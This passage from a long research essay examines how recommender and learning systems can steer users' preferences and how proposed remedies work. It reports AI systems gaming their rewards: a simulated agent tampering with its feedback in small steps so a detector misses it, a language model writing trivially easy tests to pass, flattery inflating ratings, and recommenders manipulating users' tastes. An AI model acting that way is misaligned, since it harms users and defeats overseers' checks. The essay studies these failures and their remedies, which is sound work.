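| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL achieved the most engagement by concentrating users in one region of the circle, far from where they began. The content they ended up choosing had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved them the same way, but not as far. With the penalty, RL raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and kept users much closer to both baselines. Their choices scored higher under their initial preferences than under their current ones, so D was −0.93.

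The loss in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is 30 percent, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. A platform that values a gain of less than 1 percent in viewing time, as YouTube did when it adapted its learning rule, would probably not call that slight.

### Training without access to true preferences

A real platform would have to train and evaluate the policy with the learned user model, so the researchers tested this too. The true scores below use the simulated users' actual preferences, and the predicted scores use the learned model's estimates:

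| RL policy | Trained with | True combined score | Predicted combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty | Simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized policy did almost as well when trained with the learned model as with the simulated users. The learned model correctly ranked both penalized policies above both unpenalized ones, but it put the two penalized policies in the wrong order.

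The predicted values were less reliable than the rankings. The worst policy had a true score of 3.36, but the model predicted 7.17, so a designer who rejected every policy with a predicted score below 5 would have approved it. Most of this error came from estimating what users would have wanted under random recommendations. Judged by those preferences, the items they picked were worth −1.83, but the model estimated 1.48.

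The training data should have made this baseline unusually easy to learn. In half of the histories, the recommender showed the random recommender's uniform slate 80 percent of the time, so about two-fifths of all slates matched it exactly. An ordinary platform records far fewer random recommendations.

### What does the combined score measure?

The penalized policies were trained to maximize the combined score, so its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that training worked, just as an engagement score of 7.49 shows that training for engagement worked. The rise is not independent evidence that users were better off. The researchers' plots of users' preferences over time confirm that the penalty prevented the large move around the circle. But the directions on the circle don't stand for particular tastes, so nothing in the simulation makes 130° better for a user than 270°. A stronger test would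 judge the policy by something it was not trained on, such as whether people approve of how their tastes have changed.

The simulation also can't show how common the problem is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that reward an RL system for changing preferences, which is a sensible way to test a remedy. They acknowledge that not all real recommenders would have this incentive, and that real preferences may change in more complex ways, for example through beliefs about the world. Learning such changes might take much more data, and more variety in it.

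### When a wrong choice model looks like a changed preference

With real users, a platform could check whether the model predicts choices but could not check the estimated preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of an incorrect choice model by giving the network incorrect values of β. The preference estimates remained fairly good, and the model predicted choices less accurately, so a platform might be able to detect the error and improve the model.

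That check fails if two explanations predict the same choices. Suppose the viewer at (0.6, 0.8) used to pick cooking from an evenly divided slate 55 percent of the time and now picks it 69 percent of the time. Their tastes may be the same while β has risen from 1 to 4, or β may still be 1 while their preferences have moved to about (0.18, 0.98). Adding videos that mix politics and cooking would distinguish the two explanations, but more slates of only pure politics and pure cooking would not. The viewer would pick the mixed videos most often if their tastes were unchanged, and pure cooking most often if their tastes had moved. Varied slates therefore help identify preferences as well as predict the effects of new policies.

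Other errors come from misjudging which options the person could consider. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they were effectively unable to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes they compared both will infer that they value flashy packaging. Similarly, a recommender may infer that someone has lost interest in items they never scrolled down to see.

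Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in a model of human behavior, such as a choice model, can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Even then, the reward error is guaranteed to be small only if the choice model is close to how people actually choose. In simulations of movie recommendations, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, compared several choice models with what users watched on their own and concluded that a single model for everyone is too limited.

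People may also choose differently because they have learned how the recommender works. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a custom music player and told them different things about its algorithm, while controlling the actual recommendations. Participants who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterward, nearly half reported adapting their behavior on the platforms they normally use. Some said they ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it.

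This is a particular problem when predicting the effects of a new policy. Someone who discovers that a new recommender reacts strongly to every click may stop clicking on songs they enjoy. Under a choice model that assumes clicks depend only on the songs, this would look like a change in taste.

### Are random recommendations a natural baseline?

Even with perfect estimates, the penalty depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal baseline in which a person knows about all available content and fully controls how their own preferences develop. Because nobody can collect data from such a person, Carroll and colleagues approximate this baseline with random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's ability to steer preferences.

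Random recommendations still influence people, because they reflect what is in the catalog. Suppose 90 percent of a platform's videos are about politics, 10 percent are about cooking, and preferences follow the mere-exposure rule. A random feed would pull a viewer whose preferences for politics and cooking start at (0.6, 0.8) toward (0.9, 0.1). The method would treat the loss of interest in cooking as natural and penalize a recommender that preserved that interest. In the simulation, the catalog was uniform, but users still drifted toward the peak at 80° that the researchers had built in.

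A random feed also doesn't resemble life without a recommender, where people search for things, subscribe to channels and ask friends. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people might leave.

Random recommendations can also be harmful in themselves. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) compares policies in simulations where preferences respond to recommendations. With data on the action genre, random recommendations led to a click 49 percent of the time and to harm 16.2 percent of the time. The best policy in the comparison led to a click 81 percent of the time and to harm 5.5 percent of the time. That policy's objective heavily penalized harm, so the result does not show that random recommendations are worse than maximizing engagement alone.

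A chronological feed is a more realistic baseline, and platforms can assign it to people at random, as in the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. But an existing user's chronological feed may still contain the algorithmic effects it is meant to exclude, through accounts the user followed while the algorithm was on.

### Initial preferences and the cost of discovery

Using initial preferences as the baseline avoids having to estimate what would have happened under another policy, but it makes every change suspect. In the economic model of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), people infer their own preferences from what they have consumed, so a low initial rating may be a mistaken guess about something they have never tried.

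Suppose a viewer expects to rate documentaries at 0.1, but would rate them at 0.9 after watching one. She rates a familiar series at 0.7 throughout. Even if random recommendations would also have led her to like documentaries, later documentaries score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.9 under the equally weighted objective, while the series scores 2.1, so the system keeps showing her the series. If the objective left out her initial preferences, documentaries would score 1.8 and the series 1.4.

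Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline and warn against a system that tries to keep people the same. They combine the two baselines with current engagement because they don't trust any of them alone. This reduces the harm if one baseline is badly wrong, but as the documentary example shows, a bad baseline can still change which content the system recommends.

"Initial" preferences are also only the ones users have when the records begin. Someone who joins a platform after years on other social media brings preferences that other recommenders may already have influenced.

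### When the system changes its estimate

A correction to the recommender's estimate of a user's tastes can also look like a change in the tastes themselves. Suppose a viewer would watch 60 percent of the celebrity videos she was shown and 30 percent of any others, but the recommender underestimates her interest and includes only 2 celebrity videos in every 100. She watches about 31 of the 100, and 4 percent of those are celebrity videos. If its estimate is corrected and it includes 20, she watches 36, and a third of those are celebrity videos. She spends more time on the platform and watches a very different mix of videos, although her tastes haven't changed.

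*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) argues that something like this happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of these videos for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

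The researchers analyzed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. About 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder video, compared with 2 percent of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

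To find out why, Luo and colleagues separated what the platform recommended from how people responded. The number of videos a user watches in a category equals the number recommended multiplied by the fraction of those the user watches. After the campaign, recommendations shifted toward categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9 percent relative to the control group, while the share about books fell by 2.4 percent.

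The fraction of recommended videos that people watched also rose in almost every category, but it did not rise significantly more in categories related to celebrities. If the campaign had given people a new taste for celebrity content, those categories should have shown the largest increases. The researchers infer that the reminder videos revealed an interest the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender then matched users with videos more accurately.

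This explanation is plausible, especially since the boost affected at most one video per user, but it is not conclusive. A recommender that learns from clicks would also show more games to someone who had come to like games. The extra videos might be weaker matches than the earlier ones, which would hold down the fraction watched and hide the change in taste. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a change in users, such as a stronger attachment to the platform. However, users did not spend more time on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control. As the researchers expected, the effect on recommendations of celebrity content also appeared largest for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

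If the slates record only broad categories, better matching of videos to users could look like a preference shift in the estimates. Suppose the recommender shows the same number of gaming videos but chooses ones that suit the user better. The user will pick gaming videos more often, and the logit model will estimate a stronger preference for gaming.

An experiment on YouTube shows that a feed can change substantially without any change in a person's preferences. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real people who watched far-right videos, then switch to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar recommendations after about 30 moderate videos, whether the account had previously watched 30 videos or 120. Homepage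 recommendations took longer to change. Someone inferring the account's preferences from its recommendations would have wrongly concluded that they had become more moderate.

### Using random videos as a test

These possibilities are hard to separate using ordinary records. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that an item's click rate depends partly on which users the recommender showed it to, and therefore on the recommender's earlier estimate of the item's appeal. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2025) adjusts for the recommender's predictions to estimate how recommendations affect ratings. This method improved recommendations in simulations, but a more accurate estimate of a rating does not by itself show whether the user's taste has changed.

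Randomly chosen videos offer a more direct test, because better matching cannot explain a change in how someone responds to them. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which for two weeks replaced some recommendations with videos drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about the replacements. The data cover 27,285 people and 1.19 million showings of random videos, or about 43 per person, alongside 322 million ordinary recommendations.

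A platform could use such videos to compare people before and after their recommendations change. To attribute any difference to a particular recommender, it would also have to assign recommenders to people at random. The existing data are less suited to estimating how preferences would develop under an entirely random feed, because each random video appeared among hundreds of ordinary recommendations.

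### Has anyone applied the method to real users?

No one appears to have published a test of the complete method on real users, and the nearest evidence concerns only parts of it. For *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated users to test ways of asking new YouTube Music users about their tastes. The simulations reliably predicted how the algorithms would perform on key measures after deployment. This supports testing policies on learned user models, but the study did not try to predict how a recommender changes people's tastes.

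*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models as simulated users. In one test, a recommender showed 50 of them only action and horror movies, and they then rated 500 randomly selected movies. They tended to rate action and horror higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and most other genres lower. The researchers treat this as a reproduction of the mere-exposure effect but call for further validation. The test doesn't show how strongly the same recommendations would affect people.

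Data on what real users say they want could help check estimated preferences, but such data rarely follow people over time. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommenders, matched stated preferences with clicks for 698 users. The data included only the current version of each preference profile, so they can't show whether anyone's preferences had changed.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) did measure change over time in real data, using a different approach. It applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each category of book, the measure adds up the interest a user's ratings show between an unusually high level of interest and an unusually low one. A larger total is supposed to mean that the user needed more effort to show the recommender that their preferences had changed. Barrier-to-Exit increased significantly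 over the two decades, even after adjusting for how many books people rated.

The data contain ratings but not recommendations, so they can't show that Amazon's recommender caused the increase. Barrier-to-Exit can also be calculated only for people whose ratings in some category fell from high to low, which was 50,626 of about 15 million users. If the recommender had made it so difficult to change that some people never did, the measure would exclude them.

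## Can a system be trained to have no reason to steer preferences?

A penalty on preference shifts works only if designers can measure the shifts and decide which ones to punish. They could instead train the system so that changing a person's preferences earns it nothing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to do this. The system still earns reward for what its actions do outside the person's mind, but not for changing what the person wants.

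### Delicate states and stable ones

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of an MDP into a robust part and a "delicate" part. A delicate state is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Preferences have both features. Nobody could easily score every political outlook a viewer might come to hold, and it might be wrong to try. Other things can be delicate for different reasons. For example, the law may forbid a trader to move an asset's price deliberately, and a system that can alter its own reward function may remove the punishment for doing so.

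Removing the incentive to control a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that harm is unlikely to happen as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and face influences from many directions.

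### Scoring an action without its effect on preferences

The path-specific objective scores each possible action in three steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as showing nothing.
2. Compute how the person's preferences would develop after the default action. Call these preferences θ̄₀, θ̄₁, θ̄₂ and so on.
3. Compute the total reward that the real action would earn if the outside world responded to it but the person's preferences followed θ̄.

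The result is the expected value of

Σₜ R_θ̄ₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

which is the real-time reward with θ̄ₜ in place of θₜ. The external states sₜ are the ones that would follow the real action if the person had preferences θ̄. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this total minus the total for the default action, but subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which is best.

Suppose a recommender shows a viewer one video today and one tomorrow, and earns 1 point per click. The viewer clicks on a recipe with probability 0.6 and on a political video with probability 0.5. They always come back tomorrow if they click today, and half the time if they don't. Seeing a political video today raises their probability of clicking on another one tomorrow to 0.9. The recommender can also show a recipe with a calendar reminder. The viewer clicks on this recipe with probability 0.5, but always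 comes back because of the reminder. The default action is to show nothing, which leaves their preferences unchanged.

| Today's video | Click today | Return tomorrow | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 + (0.80 × 0.60) = 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Recipe with reminder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 + (1.00 × 0.60) = 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Political video | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 + (0.75 × 0.90) = 1.175 | 0.50 + (0.75 × 0.60) = 0.95 |

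An ordinary recommender that plans two steps ahead shows the political video. The path-specific objective replaces tomorrow's 0.9 with 0.6, the best click rate the system could get from a viewer it had not steered. This removes the 0.225 clicks gained by steering, so the recipe with the reminder becomes the best choice. A system with a one-step horizon would show the plain recipe because it ignores return visits. The path-specific objective therefore still lets the system plan for long-term effects that occur through the outside world, such as return visits.

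It also ignores indirect influence. If a recommendation leads someone to follow an account whose posts later change their tastes, the system gets no credit for that change either.

Designers can estimate θ̄ by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how preferences usually develop, or by assuming that preferences stay fixed. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action it helps to score, because the system could then earn reward by influencing the estimate.

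### Not intending a change and not causing one

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path. A path-specific agent scores each plan as though the person stays where they are, so it takes the long path. With an 11-point penalty for barging, which neither agent's objective includes, the ordinary agent would score −1 and the path-specific agent 1.

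The researchers then make the agent act at random 10 percent of the time, so that it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short path. It earns 1.43 points on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, because the agent responds to a change without trying to cause it.

This is less reassuring when the change is in someone's preferences. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy content, if the default action is to do nothing, the system leaves Bob alone while he is unconverted. But if a friend converts him, showing him the content scores 100 at the current step and doing nothing scores −100. The default would return him to his old preferences at the next step, so the system scores all later steps by those preferences whatever it does now. It therefore shows the content,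 which keeps him converted, and then faces the same choice again. Bob stays converted indefinitely, even though the system gets no credit for keeping him that way.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a test by which an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. If the viewer in the example were certain to warm to politics by tomorrow, the ordinary recommender would switch to the recipe with the reminder, which would then earn 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. By this test, it shows the political video in order to change the viewer's taste. The system that keeps Bob converted has no such intention, because it would show him the content for today's 100 points even if he were certain to remain a believer.

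An instrumental control incentive is related to intention but distinct from it. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) introduced the formal definition of these incentives in *Agent Incentives* and note that it leaves out side effects.

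Influence incentives, as Carroll and colleagues define them, include side effects, and they can survive under this kind of scoring. They show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it and score his life at −10 per step. If the assistant scores that life by the preferences he would have had without its help, it still does best by pushing him into poetry. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but he ends up miserable.

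### A recommender that still changed its users

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as robust, assuming that it is wrong to try to change people's tastes but fine to win their loyalty with good service. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, since someone may keep coming back out of compulsion.

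In this simulation, population-based training creates the incentive to change preferences by copying the most successful recommenders, so the researchers changed the score used to select them. They tried calculating it with preferences fixed at their starting values, with preferences simulated as they would develop under random recommendations, and with the assumption that each user's favorite type of article becomes slightly more appealing at every step.

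Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed at about the usual rate, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving recommenders between groups of users instead. This reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often.

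Users' preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so their preferences are not stable, and good recommendations change them even when the system has no incentive to do so. The same could happen to a real person if the content that interests them most also radicalizes them, because a system would have reason to show it for the immediate click alone.

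Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behavior that causes harm, but they can't prove that it is stable, because they can't test every behavior. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is evidence that some political opinions are less stable than Farquhar and colleagues hoped, since the feed shifted those opinions whether or not the algorithm had an incentive to.

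### Preferences that no experiment can observe

The path-specific objective also depends on a combination of circumstances that never occurs. Suppose a recommendation leads a viewer to follow a political account, which adds videos to their feed and gradually changes their tastes. The score counts the first effect but not the second. To calculate the score, a designer needs to know how often the viewer would click if their feed included the account but their tastes had developed without it. Randomly assigning recommendations can't produce such a viewer, because anyone who gets the account in their feed is also exposed to its influence.

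Farquhar and colleagues show that this problem is general. Except for effects within a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantity that the objective requires. A designer can compute it in a simulator by setting the feed and the tastes separately, or estimate it with further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that even an inaccurate estimate of θ̄ removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action. A bad estimate can still make the recommendations worse. The designer must also draw the causal graph, observe at least part of the person's mental state, and decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical decision.

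### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler remedy, in which a designer trains a separate model of the user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks the recommender gets. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a path-specific objective that holds preferences fixed. In the two-day example, the model would predict a click rate of 0.5 for a political video tomorrow whatever the system showed today, so steering the user would not increase the system's reward.

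The frozen model must predict what the original user would click on. If its training data come from long sessions, it may learn that people click on political videos more often after seeing other political videos, which would again give the system a reason to steer preferences. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own.

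Most other remedies for reward tampering don't work for recommenders because they require what Kasirzadeh and Evans call "uninformativity". Clicks depend on the user's preferences, so they violate this condition. If designers hid the clicks from the system, it couldn't learn which recommendations succeed.

A frozen model avoids this problem, but Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that it is a "quick fix", partly because it can go out of date. If a user takes up politics unprompted and clicks on the few political videos they see, a system with an outdated model will keep showing them very few. The general path-specific objective doesn't require uninformativity, because it allows preferences to affect the rest of the state, but using it involves simulating the clicks an unsteered user would have made.

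Regular updates would help with the user who takes up politics, but they can be slow to work. Luo and colleagues point out that feedback becomes "self-censoring" when a recommender underestimates an interest, because the recommender then rarely shows the content that would reveal its mistake. Updates can also bring back the incentive to steer preferences, since a system that plans beyond the next update can gain by changing the preferences the new model will learn.

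Carroll and colleagues add that retraining may not undo a change in preferences. If designers first model Bob when he is a believer, the frozen model rewards the system for showing him conspiracy content, even if he later loses interest on his own. If they retrain the model while he is still a believer, he will again say that he wants the content.

### Asking about one action while taking another

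A system can also learn from a person's approval without a frozen model of their preferences. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and that might learn to make the user easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks the person to evaluate the other, and learns only from that evaluation.

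Suppose a user thinks honest advice deserves a 7 and flattery a 4, but flattery puts them in a good mood that adds 5 points to their next rating. If they rate what the system just did, flattery gets a 9 and honest advice a 7. Now suppose the system takes each action half the time and asks the user to rate an action chosen independently of the one it took. The good mood adds an average of 2.5 points to both ratings, so honest advice averages 9.5 and flattery 6.5.

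Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The positions of movable blocks encode its feedback, so it can tamper with the feedback by pushing them. The table shows results for their main task:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
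| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Most of the improvement came from approval training itself, in which the agent considers only the current step and the approver takes the future into account. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the same rate as the agent with secure feedback.

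The proof assumes that tampering raises or lowers all ratings by the same amount, as the good mood does, but a change in preferences usually doesn't. Suppose the system shows Bob the content half the time, and he then evaluates an independently chosen action. Because he is a believer half the time, the content gets an average rating of (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 and doing nothing gets (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so training makes the system more likely to show the content. If the system had begun by showing it less than about 35 percent of the time, doing nothing would have had the higher average. Uesato and colleagues recognize that some actions improve their own ratings in this way, and they suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough.

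### Tests with persuasion and language models

Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong can defend or retreat, and an opponent wants to attack only if the player is weak. Ordinary training taught a weak player to defend so that it appeared strong. When the researchers used a path-specific objective to remove the effect of the player's choice on the opponent from training, the player learned to retreat honestly when weak.

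In the other game, an informed player could earn points only by influencing someone else's guess about a hidden number. With that influence removed, the player learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method prevents persuasion, teaching and coordination as well as deception. An alternative method checked each new policy for deception before accepting it, and it learned the best honest policy in both games. However, checking every possible situation may be impractical in larger problems.

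A later method removes the incentive to control any future state, so designers don't have to decide which states are delicate. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximize only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must judge the step without seeing what it led to. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. With MONA, it got a lower score during training, but its code did much better on unseen, high-quality tests.

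In the two-day example, an overseer could approve the calendar reminder because it brings the viewer back. But an overseer who cared only about clicks would approve the political video instead if they foresaw that it would produce the most. The system also still has an incentive to influence how the overseer judges its current step. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings, because the user is then the overseer, and a single flattering reply can win approval without any plan to change what the user will want later.

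## Whose standards should count when the person's standards change?

Anyone designing a remedy for steering has to choose which version of the person to serve. The penalty on preference shifts makes a feed's score depend partly on the tastes people started with, while the path-specific objective makes it depend on the tastes they would have had under a default action. Carroll and colleagues treat such choices as competing definitions of serving someone well. They compare eight definitions and find that each can lead a system either to influence people in ways that look wrong or to do almost nothing.

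### Eight objectives applied to Bob

In the table, R_θ(t) is short for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that a person in preference state θ gives to step t. θ_H is the preference state after the last step, and P₀ is a probability under inaction. For each formula, the last two columns show what the system does with Bob, whom conspiracy content turns into a believer, if it maximizes the formula's expected value with a single plan for at least three steps.

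| Objective | What the system maximizes | Bob starts unconverted | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R_θₜ(t) | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
| Final reward | Σₜ R_θ_H(t) | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R_θ₀(t) | Does nothing | Keeps him converted |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R_θ(t) | Does nothing | Shows the content once, then stops |
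| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R_θₜ(t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of θ₀, θ₁, … as they are under inaction | Does nothing | Does nothing, so he reverts |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t), separately at each step | Does nothing | Keeps him converted |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R_θ_p(t), for one preference state θ_p that the designer picks | Depends on θ_p | Depends on θ_p |
| ParetoUD | No sum; the policy must pass two tests, explained below | Does nothing | Does nothing, so he reverts |

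Real-time reward can be defended on the grounds that whoever lives through a moment should judge it, and final reward on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight. But hindsight doesn't protect Bob if the system can change the standards he will use when he looks back. Over ten steps, Bob scores constant content at 1,000 if he ends as a believer, and scores being left alone at 100 if he ends unconverted, so the system converts him. It does so even at a horizon of one step, where the scores are 100 and 10. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of language models on human ratings to this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it.

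Under the natural-shifts objective, the system scores each step by the preferences Bob would have had at that point if it had done nothing. If he starts as a believer, he would return to his old self after one step of inaction. The system therefore shows the content at the first step, for 100 points, and then does nothing, for 10 points a step. If it made a new plan at every step, it would always be at the first step of a plan and would never stop showing the content. The constrained objective rules this out by requiring Bob's preferences to develop exactly as they would under inaction. The system has to do nothing at the first step, which scores −100 by the believer's preferences, and let him revert.

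The natural-shifts objective, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all let Bob revert sooner or later after he becomes a believer, but only because, in the model, he reverts when left alone. If he stayed a believer under inaction, no policy could return him to his unconverted state, and that state would drop out of the set of reachable preference states. Under all three objectives, the system would then show him the content forever.

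### What goes wrong when the first self decides

Carroll and colleagues show two flaws in the argument that using the initial reward removes a system's incentive to change a person's preferences. The argument relies on the fact that later preferences never enter the sum.

One failure is called "reward lock-in". If Bob starts as a believer and later drifts back to his old outlook, the system converts him again, just as a system with a frozen model of his first preferences would. Similarly, if designers learn a therapy chatbot's reward function while its user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after the user would have begun to question them.

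Lock-in can also stop people from trying things. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a person and a robot make soup together. The person values the team's score, but also gets θ points for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate of soup they deliver. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway toward 1 and each plate moves it halfway toward 0. A person with θ = 0 gets these extra points only for plates. If they put one onion in a pot, θ rises to 0.5, and they may then want to deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximizes their initial reward therefore blocks them from the onions, even when an onion would raise the team's score. A robot that maximizes real-time reward instead blocks the plates until the person learns to like onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate.

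In the other failure, the system pushes the person away from the preferences it serves. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate the life if his assistant pushed him into it. Suppose that he initially scores each step he spends as a poet at 10 and any other step at 0, but that once he is a poet he scores a step as a poet at −10 and any other step at 0. He remains a poet only as long as the assistant keeps encouraging him. If it encourages him throughout a ten-step horizon, he is a poet for nine steps. Those steps are worth 90 by his initial preferences and inaction is worth 0, so the assistant makes him a poet. The same nine steps are worth −90 by the preferences he has at the time. The assistant would do the same if he came to hate being a poet a hundred times as much, because it counts only his initial scores.

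Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is less plausible, works the same way. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His score then rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one.

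An assistant that maximizes real-time reward has no reason to make Derek miserable, but it converts Bob. Maximizing initial reward keeps Bob from being converted but leaves Derek miserable. Maximizing final reward fails both men. In Derek's case, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, so he gives up poetry, regains his ambition, and looks back fondly on nine steps that he hated at the time.

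### Changes that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD avoids choosing between versions of the person by requiring a policy to be unambiguously desirable. This means that for every reachable preference state θ, the policy's expected total reward under R_θ is at least as high as inaction's. If several policies pass this test, the system must use one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher under one version's reward function and at least as high under all the others'.

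Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can persuade Taylor either way or leave things as they are. A Taylor who became a cook would prefer cooking, and one who became a teacher would prefer teaching, so no policy is best for every version of Taylor. But every version agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the assistant to recommend either career. It doesn't rank the two because it never compares one version's points with another's.

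Each step at which the system shows Bob the content lowers the unconverted Bob's total by 110 and raises the believer's by 200, so only inaction passes. Diana has the same scores, so her AI trainer never nudges her off the couch. In general, if any reachable version of a person thinks inaction is best, the system can do only what that version considers equally good.

Every reachable version of a person has a veto, including versions that only a manipulative system would create. Suppose Taylor's assistant could also turn Taylor into someone who despises all paid work. No decent policy would do this, but because it is possible, that version of Taylor can veto both careers. Giving a system more ways to change people may therefore limit what it can do for them.

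*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that in real cases the rule would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that designers who find no action that passes should ask whether to build the system at all. That suggestion is reasonable for Bob's recommender but less convincing for a tutor or a therapist, whose clients come in order to change and may resent the work at some point.

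### Philosophers on choosing for a later self

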